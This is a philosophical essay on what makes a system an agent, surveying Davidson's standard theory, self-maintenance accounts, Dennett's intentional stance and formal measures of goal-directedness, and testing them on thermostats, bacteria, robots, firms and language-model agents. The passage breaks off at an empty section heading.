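# What features make something an agent: goals, commitments and self-monitoring

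## What does it mean to call something an agent?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Philosophers have asked what acting involves since Plato and Aristotle. Biologists, economists and computer scientists now also apply the word "agent" to bacteria, firms and computer programs, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In the loosest sense, anything that changes something else can count as an agent, as when fire acts on the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry opens with that example and distinguishes it from two other kinds of doing. Ants that build a nest, or a cat that stalks a bird, act in a sense that the fire does not. A long tradition holds that people who make a phone call or knit a sweater do something no other animal can. Much of the dispute about agency is over which of these kinds of doing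 is enough to make something an agent.

### Raising an arm

Modern discussions usually start from an example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up. But an arm can also go up without its owner raising it, for instance because someone tickles him in his sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the arm's going up from the raising of it. A few remarks earlier, he had drawn a related contrast from the person's own point of view. A person does not have to wait for his arm to go up, since he can raise it, but he does have to wait for the violent thudding of his heart to subside.

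Philosophers have often credited Wittgenstein's passage about raising an arm with starting contemporary action theory, according to *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022), and much of that theory consists of proposals for what makes a movement an action. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already proposed that a desire or an act of will causes the movement. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to subtract the movement from the action. On their view, raising an arm does not break down into a movement plus something simpler, and Wittgenstein need not have thought that it did.

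### Intentional under some description

The answer that became standard centres on intention. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for the person's reason for acting. She had to specify this sense because someone who knocks a cup off a table when startled can also say why it happened. The question does not apply if the person replies that he did not know he was doing it, but it does if he replies "for no particular reason", since he then accepts the question and just has no reason to give. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social. It is unusual in starting with what people can ask one another, before any theory of what goes on in their heads.

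A single piece of behaviour can pass Anscombe's test under one description and fail it under another. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down, works the handle of a pump, fills the water tank of a house and, because the water is poisonous, poisons the people inside. Suppose he knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe observed that this reply is not among the answers that mark an action as intentional, and then asked whether a man can settle what he intends just by what he says about it.

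Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection whose first essay dates from 1963, supplies the example that many later writers use. A person flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a burglar that someone is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The person turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally, but these are the same event, so alerting the burglar is still something he did.

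In an essay of 1971 Davidson made this into a general criterion. A person is the agent of an event if and only if there is at least one description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. He tried the criterion on three ways of spilling coffee:

- He tips out the cup on purpose, knowing what is in it.
- He tips out the cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea. He does not spill the coffee intentionally, but he does intentionally spill the contents of the cup, so the spilling is his action.
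- Someone jiggles his hand. Nothing he does here is intentional under any description, and he is not the agent, although it is still correct English to say that he spilled the coffee.

As the last case suggests, grammar is a poor guide to agency. "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" both have an active verb, but only drugging the sentry is an action. The criterion also covers mistakes. Strictly speaking, nobody can intentionally misread a sign, but misreading is still an action because the person was intentionally reading.

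On the *standard conception* of action, intentional action comes first, and whatever else a person does counts as action because of its tie to something intentional. Philosophers differ over how to count actions. Alvin Goldman (1970) held that turning on the light and unintentionally alerting the burglar are two actions, the first of which generates the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry treats this as another version of the same conception, since the unintentional action still depends on the intentional one. Either way, it follows that an agent is a being with the capacity to act intentionally.

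### Reasons as causes

Davidson's explanation of what makes an action intentional, with refinements by others, is the *standard theory* of action. It starts from what he called a primary reason, which consists of a "pro attitude" and a belief. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views and passing whims. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing, like Davidson's example of a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. The belief is that the action is of the kind the person has the attitude towards. The person in the lit room wanted the light on and believed that flipping the switch would turn it on. Davidson claimed that such a pair both makes sense of the action and causes it.

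The second claim was the controversial one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates the argument for it with an example. Larry goes to a barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Either desire gives him a reason to go, but suppose he went for the haircut. Something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the reason he merely had. On Davidson's account, the difference is that his desire for a haircut, together with his belief that he could get one there, caused him to go.

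A. I. Melden (1961) had objected that causes and effects must be logically independent, but a driver signals a turn intentionally only if he means to signal one. Defenders of causal explanation reply that two descriptions can be logically tied even when one of the things described causes the other. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. Most philosophers now accept this reply. A minority still explain actions by their purposes alone, and they handle Larry's case by asking whether he would have gone if Gus had sold soda but cut no hair.

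On the standard theory, a system is an agent if its beliefs and desires can cause movements that they also make sense of. They must be able to do so in the right way, so a movement that a desire causes by a fluke does not count. Most current versions add intentions as distinct states between the desire and the movement. One can accept the standard conception without the theory, as those who reject causal accounts of reasons do.

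Davidson acknowledges in the introduction to his essays that the request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered". His criterion uses what a person intends to distinguish the person's actions from the other events in their life, so it presupposes something that can intend.

### Too demanding for animals, too thin for people

Most defenders of the standard theory take beliefs and desires to be representations, internal states that stand for how things are or might be. Many animals may not have such states. Davidson himself argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, which on his view requires language, and concluded that animals other than humans do not act intentionally. Given his criterion of action, it seems to follow that these animals do not act at all.

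Hardly anyone now denies that animals can be agents. People explain what a squirrel is doing by saying that it thinks there are nuts in the yard, and the explanation works. Wittgenstein gave a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention, and Anscombe accepted that animals have intentions. Also, if infants and our evolutionary ancestors were not agents of any kind, it is hard to see how full human agency could have developed from what they had.

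Human action raises a similar difficulty. *Which actions?* objects that the belief-desire model leaves out much of what people do spontaneously, from skill or strong feeling. A practised driver changing gear, or a jazz musician answering a phrase, does not stop to reason. Defenders of the theory reply that beliefs and desires can produce action without conscious thought, and that skilled performances usually serve some longer-term intention, such as getting home. This reply is fairly convincing for the driver. For simple organisms, defenders usually narrow the claim, so that the standard theory describes intentional agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. That is reasonable, but it means giving up on explaining agency in general.

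Other critics argue that the theory leaves out too much. Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to act on that desire. David Velleman (1992) took this further, arguing that because a person can apparently disown any of the attitudes that cause his behaviour, explaining a movement by a desire and a belief seems to leave the person out. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Velleman looked for an attitude that nobody can disown while still acting, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman appealed instead to a person's standing intentions about which desires to count as reasons.

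Alfred Mele (2003) replied that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. A person who acts on a motive he rejects still takes part in the action, though defectively. And the standard theory was never meant to explain self-control or freedom. Mele seems right on this point, since a smoker who lights a cigarette against his own better wishes has still lit it.

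### Three questions

These arguments often run together three questions:

1. What makes an event an action?
2. What makes a system an agent?
3. What makes an agent a person, or a responsible one?

The answers to these questions can differ in the same case. An adult in a deep sleep is an agent even though he is doing nothing, and if he twitches, the twitch is not an action. A dog that takes a sausage from the table acts, though few people would hold it morally responsible. The questions are understandably confused because, as Davidson noted, to call somebody the agent of an event is typically to accuse him or assign responsibility. But Davidson's coffee cases concern events, the dispute about squirrels concerns systems, and Velleman and Mele are arguing largely about what is special to persons. The subject here is what makes a system an agent. The standard conception cannot settle that alone,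 because its examples all involve someone who can plainly form intentions.

### Terms and test cases

A *belief* is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and can be true or false. A *desire* is a state that inclines its owner to bring something about. An *intention* is the state of having settled on doing something, now or later. A *goal* is a state of affairs towards which a system directs its behaviour across varied circumstances. Calling something a goal doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Computer scientists add two terms. The *environment* is everything outside the system that it can observe or affect, and a *policy* is the rule, explicit or not, that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. For example, a thermostat's complete policy might be to heat below 19 degrees and stop above 21.

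A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it produces text by making these predictions one after another. A *language-model agent* is a language model that other software runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. The model writes a command, and the software executes it and returns the result before the model writes the next one. Engineers chose the name "agent" for these systems, but whether they are agents in the sense discussed here is a separate question.

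Six cases will serve to test the definitions.

- A thermostat measures one quantity and operates one switch. If it is an agent, a great many other devices are too.
- A bacterium swims towards food by registering whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, and changing direction more often when it falls. It has no nervous system, but it does maintain its own body.
- A robot vacuum cleaner maps a flat, steers round the furniture and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. Its manufacturer chose what it is for.
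- A company signs contracts, borrows money and sues its rivals, yet everything it does, some person or machine does for it.
- A language-model agent, asked to repair a faulty program, reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. It can also produce a fluent answer to Anscombe's "Why?", whether or not the answer gives the real explanation.
- An adult human deliberates, makes plans, acts from habit, and can usually say what he is doing. Any acceptable definition has to include him.

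The human easily passes the standard theory's test. The company is a harder case, because Davidson held that our most basic actions are bodily movements, and a company has no body of its own. (He used "movement" broadly, to include deciding and computing.) Stoutland (2008) argues that actions do not consist of such movements and that social groups are therefore genuine agents.

Whether a machine is an agent depends largely on what it takes to have a belief. If it is enough that we can predict a system's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it, there is no obvious reason not to call some machines intentional agents. If the system must have internal states that really represent the world, it is far less clear that any machine qualifies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency points out. The same entry describes a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues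 (2009) that doesn't require mental states but does require, among other things, that an agent maintain itself through its own metabolism. By that measure, a bacterium is an agent, but no artificial system built so far is.

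## What is the least that agency requires?

The least demanding definitions count a system as an agent if it does anything at all. Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024) collect several of these in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*. The philosopher Samir Okasha's "minimal concept" of agency is "simply that of doing something or behaving". For the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or hands. Tosic and Agha's "weak autonomous agency" requires a system to control its own state, react to events and persist over time.

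A thermostat meets all of these definitions, because it has a sensor and a switch and keeps reacting to the temperature for years. So do the bacterium and the robot vacuum cleaner. An engineer may want one word for all these systems, but the definitions leave out whatever makes people hesitate to call a thermostat an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996) came closer to capturing this by defining an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and whose actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat affects what it senses later by warming the room. Whether it has its own agenda is harder to say, and the definition gives no way to tell.

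In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most definitions rely on undefined words like "goal" and "action". They proposed that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions: it marks itself off from its surroundings (individuality), it is the source of its exchanges with them (interactional asymmetry), and it acts by norms of its own (normativity).

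### Individuality

An observer can draw a boundary around almost anything. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody works there. The parts of a clock hold together, but what belongs to the clock as a clock still depends on the people who use it to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues want a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Their criterion is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and sustains at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation.

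A bacterium meets this criterion because its chemical reactions produce its membrane, which keeps the reactions going by holding their ingredients together. A thermostat does not, because its sensor and switch do not make or repair each other and would last just as well disconnected. Whether the boiler is part of the system or part of its environment also depends only on our purposes. The vacuum cleaner has a clearer boundary, since its parts move together, but sharing a casing is not enough to meet the criterion.

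One argument for requiring agents to mark themselves off from their surroundings is that the alternative leads to a regress. If an agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would be another agent, who would need another observer, and so on. This shows only that some agents must mark themselves off, because the regress stops at the first observer who does. An engineer who is an individual in the required sense could mark off a vacuum cleaner, so the case against counting artefacts as agents depends mostly on the condition about norms.

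### Interactional asymmetry

An agent is a source of activity, but it is hard to say what that means. A gliding bird steers with slight movements of its wings but lets the wind carry it, so being a source of activity doesn't seem to require supplying the energy. It is also hard to define a source statistically, as something whose changes regularly come before changes in its surroundings, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with gravity and the air in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start.

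Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation, they write:

- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), during a period T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry comes from the third, in which the system's own state alters some of the conditions, p, for a time. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change S. She loses contact with the ground, which changes p, and gravity then pulls her down.

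The vacuum cleaner seems to pass, since it changes its contact with the furniture by turning its wheels. Even the thermostat might, because closing the switch changes how the room gains heat. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as one more variable, which is awkward for an account designed to do without observers.

### Normativity

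An agent can succeed or fail at what it does. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not actions, because she isn't trying to achieve anything by them and they cannot succeed or fail. Similarly, a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the standard by which an agent succeeds or fails must come from its own organisation. A bacterium, for example, has to keep its reactions going or it dies, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad for it, regardless of any observer.

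The thermostat fails most clearly here, because somebody else chose the 19 degrees and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. The clean floor is likewise the owner's norm, not the vacuum cleaner's. The vacuum cleaner's return to the charger looks more like self-maintenance, since the machine stops without power. But a flat battery doesn't make it fall apart, and it will probably work again after a month in a cupboard, whereas a bacterium that has starved to death won't recover.

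Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the exchange? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
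| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to a system in a particular interaction, so the person in the third row is an agent when she reaches for a glass, even though she is not the agent of her tremor.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. It alternates straight runs with tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it. On average, the bacterium drifts towards the sugar.

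A bacterium can swim toward sugar without representing where the sugar is. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it detects only the rise and fall of a single quantity and has no access to its own movement through space. The sugar feeds the reactions that build and power its flagella. The bacterium therefore changes its own interaction with the water in a way that helps maintain the processes that made the change possible.

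Their example is specifically swimming that depends on the cell's metabolism. They think an agent must regulate its behaviour as a whole, and they leave open whether a reflex that benefits an organism but runs independently of the rest of it counts as agency. A bacterium that steered exactly the same way whether fed or starving would be a doubtful case.

### Whole-organism behaviour

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also looked for a kind of agency that simple organisms could have. Primitive agency is coordinated, functioning behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". It requires no beliefs, intentions or other representations. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in water, acts when it turns its body so that its gullet faces food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane, because the organism as a whole is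 not doing anything then. Shivering and sneezing are useful behaviours of a whole animal, but Burge classes them as passive because they normally come from peripheral systems. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, examines the view in detail.

A swimming bacterium would presumably qualify as an agent, since swimming is one of Burge's model cases. His account covers only organisms, so it excludes the thermostat and the vacuum cleaner.

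Pollon objects that it is unclear what "central" means in a single cell. In larger animals, Burge roughly equates central processes with those the central nervous system controls. The nearest equivalent in a paramecium is the nucleus, but the nucleus helps regulate almost everything the cell does, so all the cell's behaviour would count as action. If we require direct control instead, swimming no longer counts as action, because sensors and electrochemical gates at the cell's surface control it. Pollon concludes that no biological finding could refute the account. This is a fair criticism of the criterion, although Burge relied mainly on examples and said the criterion was not a definition.

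Pollon proposes instead that basic agents move towards the place that is best for them overall, given several needs that often compete. The freshwater alga *Chlamydomonas* does this when it swims in response to light. A thermostat does not qualify because it does not move. The vacuum cleaner does trade off dirt against battery charge, but it has no biological needs.

### Direction from inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea separate agency from goal-directedness. On their view, a goal-directed system returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from many starting points because a larger field guides it. Sunlight guides a sunflower as it turns through the day, and gravity guides a rock down a well, so even the rock is minimally goal-directed. They consider a system an agent only to the extent that the guiding field and the part it guides both lie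 inside the system.

A rip current may carry one swimmer away from the shore against her will, while another may swim out to escape some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer is the agent of her own movement, because her own wants direct her muscles. Babcock and McShea allow that sunflowers "may well be agents", but following the sun would not be enough to make them agents.

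Agency then comes in degrees, and more layers of internal control generally mean more of it. A bacterium has some, and so does a hurricane, whose rotation directs the formation of its own eye. By the same reasoning, a thermostat has a little agency, since its sensor controls its switch. A robot vacuum has more, because its map directs its route and its route directs its wheels.

On Babcock and McShea's account, a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is directing it. Likewise, a dung beetle gains agency when experimenters cover its view of the sky, even though it can no longer find its way from the dung pile. Babcock and McShea embrace this odd consequence, but it seems wrong. A sugar gradient affects where a bacterium goes only through the bacterium's own machinery, whereas a rip current carries a swimmer along whatever she does. Someone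 who follows a map is no less an agent than someone who is lost. But Babcock and McShea are right that being directed towards an end isn't enough for agency, and that it matters where the direction comes from.

### Does self-maintenance rule out machines?

The main objection to Barandiaran and colleagues is that tying agency to self-maintenance excludes artefacts by definition. On their account, a robot could plan, learn and carry out difficult tasks for years and still not be an agent, even though a bacterium is one.

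In the original paper, Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads them as requiring a metabolism. The self-sustaining network could consist of patterns of neural activity, or of habits that persist because the system keeps acting on them. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that being alive is not one of the three conditions, and argues that this approach can extend agency to groups and to combinations of people and machines. Barandiaran and colleagues do exclude any system whose norms all come from outside, such as one that only optimises a function somebody else fixed.

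Defenders of the self-maintenance view would reply to this objection that unless a system's norms come from within it, its goals are only an observer's description. We say that a thermostat aims at 19 degrees, but an engineer testing the boiler might say that it aims to switch the boiler on and off. Neither outcome is better or worse for the thermostat. The reply shows that some fact about the system must make a goal its own, but not that only self-maintenance can do so. People pursue goals that endanger their lives, which is one reason to allow norms that sustain a habit or a social identity instead of a body. If such norms count, it is harder to explain why nothing in a machine could play the same role.

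Other critics think the bar is already too low. The philosopher James DiFrisco thinks that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks attributing a kind of hidden self-awareness to every organism (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *Biological agency* criticises the claim that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues largely avoid both criticisms, because their conditions for agency don't mention awareness and they describe the sort of mechanism that would meet those conditions.

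### A measurable necessary condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that does not depend on identifying a system's goals. They sort systems by how they turn inputs into outputs:

- Class I systems have no memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise.
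- Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect the response, but the rule for combining past and present stays fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

In the simplest Class III system, the output at time t is R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + noise, where I is the input and T is the current rule. The current rule and the output then determine the next rule, T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)). Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

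They simulated one system of each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each a regularly varying signal and plotted output against input. The switch produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which indicates memory, and the adaptive one traced a loop that slowly drifted. The switch responded with no lag, the ordinary memristor with a small constant lag, and the adaptive memristor with a lag that kept growing.

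The thermostat is a weak example of Class I. In the simulation, a timer flips the switch regardless of the input, which is not how a thermostat works. Kagan and colleagues also list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although the two names usually refer to the same kind of device. A thermostat that heats below 19 degrees and stops above 21 has a memory, because whether it is on at 20 degrees depends on what happened before, but it still falls short of Class III. A bacterium must compare the present concentration with a recent one, so it is at least in Class II, and its ability to adjust its sensitivity to the background level suggests Class III. The vacuum cleaner's map is a form of memory, and a vacuum cleaner that revised its cleaning strategy after each run might also reach Class III.

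The test could be useful for ruling out systems that are hard to judge by their behaviour, such as laboratory cultures of neurons. It can't detect whether a system has goals, or whose they are. The adaptive memristor passes, though few people would call it an agent. The boundary between the upper two classes depends partly on how one describes the system. Because the adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity by a fixed procedure, one could count the sensitivity as part of its internal state, which would put the device in Class II instead.

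## Is agency a fact about the system or a way of explaining it?

The biological definitions base agency on how a system is organised. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), started instead from how people predict what things will do. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as though it had them. On the standard theory, having beliefs and desires is a large part of what makes something an agent.

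### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances:

- From the *physical stance*, we predict what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner is using it.
- From the *design stance*, we ignore the physical details and assume that the thing will work as its design requires. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. The prediction fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium.
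- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act to get what it wants.

The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time, and it also works on a chess computer. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so we can narrow down the computer's next move without knowing how its program works. The stance even works a little on clams and thermostats.

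Dennett claimed that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, having a particular belief consists in being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief, and there is no further question of whether the system really has it.

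On this view, a thermostat is a believer, but only a minimal one. We could say it believes the room is too cold, but with a different sensor and switch the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagined improving it so that it could see shivering occupants, knew enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and could buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's view, quotes him as writing that there is "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to us.

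### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that his view would make anything a believer. The lectern he was speaking from behaved exactly as a rational agent would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He replied that this interpretation gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

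This reply seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that brilliant Martians might not need it to predict us, because they could calculate the motion of every particle in our bodies. We would then seem to have beliefs only relative to less intelligent observers.

Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing what he called a "real pattern". Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They still miss the pattern if they do not see that he could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, and that the market would have reacted in the same way. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

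Not everyone takes Dennett to be a realist about beliefs. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his later sketch of an emerging consensus that, "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although in practice we can't do without talking about them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reads him as holding that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. That goes further than Dennett did in 1981, when he denied that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He did accept that two interpretations of the same person might predict about equally well, with no fact to decide between them. He also left open whether anything in the brain matches the pattern in behaviour.

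The Martian example gives us good reason to think that the pattern exists whoever is looking. It leaves open how well the intentional stance has to predict and what we should compare it with. Three more recent proposals give exact answers.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A *device* explanation states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best achieves it. A falling stone is better explained as a device, because a desire to reach the ground would not account for the shape of its path. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better explained as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's numerical weights. A thermostat is a borderline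 case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

To turn this comparison into a probability, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations considered, and D is the same average for the device explanations. A set of explanations broad enough to fit almost any behaviour gives each particular behaviour a low average probability, so fitting the observed behaviour counts little in its favour.

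They tried this on a triangle moving through a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. The device explanations were rules that chose the next move from the last move and what was directly in front of the triangle. There are about 10^14 such rules, even without allowing for errors. The agent explanations had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 0.000012 and D about 0.000000013, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.999 that the triangle was an agent.

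The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and A for several paths. A lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explained as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Round in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
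| At random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The 66-step path is a useful case, because the triangle counts as an agent despite being bad at reaching its goal.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device explanations scored 64.49. Agent explanations with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, which would make the triangle a device. Agent explanations that allowed the goal to change scored 30.30, which makes it an agent. The path was the same, so the verdict depended on which explanations the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

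The difficulty remains even if every possible explanation is included. If the device explanations cover everything a computer could do, some of them calculate what an agent would do, which limits how far agent explanations can outperform device explanations. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow calculations, but then everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agent explanations. These adjustments are sensible, but they don't follow from any fact about the triangle.

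### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that comes in degrees, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

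1. Posit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness.) Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts the actual mouse. In this case, it is going towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
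4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does, and subtract the corresponding figure for a coin toss.

The result is (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5, or −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for outcomes it can't affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

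The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In a simulated grid, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 18.9 when any of four squares counted, because more policies would then succeed by luck. When MacDermott and colleagues had an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the scores were nearly equal, at 34.3 and 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better. A low score may therefore only mean that the investigator assumed the wrong goal.

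MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a rival mechanical explanation. Comparing with chance makes Dennett's lectern a problem again. If we say that the lectern can stay or leave, and posit a utility function that rewards staying, it scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse, because it always stays. If we say that leaving was never an option, it scores 0. The second description is obviously better, but we can't use the measure to show this, because it takes the options as given. MacDermott and colleagues also concede that any system without randomness can count as maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, for example, would tell us little.

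The measure also covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. If the cheese has always been on the right, a mouse that can only turn right looks as goal-directed as one that follows the smell. Distinguishing them requires observing both mice with the cheese somewhere else.

### Would it act differently if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of intervention into its definition of an agent. A system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

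Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right across ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it should choose right.

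An experimenter can test whether the mouse is an agent by making the following changes, with enough trials after each for the mouse to learn about it:

1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. Choosing left now succeeds 70% of the time. If the mouse switches to left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
2. Put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left now usually takes it to the right. If the mouse switches to left again, its policy also depends on how its choices affect its position.
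3. Disconnect the mouse's choice from its position, so that it lands on a random side whatever it chooses. If moving the cheese no longer changes its policy, the mouse was switching because of what its choices would bring about.
4. Reconnect the choice, but hand out the cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. If changing the ice no longer affects its policy, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

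Steps 1 and 3 show that the mouse is making a decision and that the cheese matters to it. Steps 2 and 4 distinguish its goal from its means. The reasoning assumes that the mouse responds in the best way to every change and never switches without a reason. Real mice don't always behave this way, and a mouse that learns slowly could fail the test even though it has a goal.

Kenton and colleagues argue that their test improves on the one by Orseau and colleagues, who consider only what a system actually does and so might mistake the rock for an agent. But the experimenter has to decide in advance which parts of the model are events, like the mouse's position, and which are the rules that govern them, like the slipperiness of the ice. MacDermott and colleagues object that an experimenter can describe the same situation without labelling any rules, and the test then finds no agent.

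### Thermostats, reflexes and their makers

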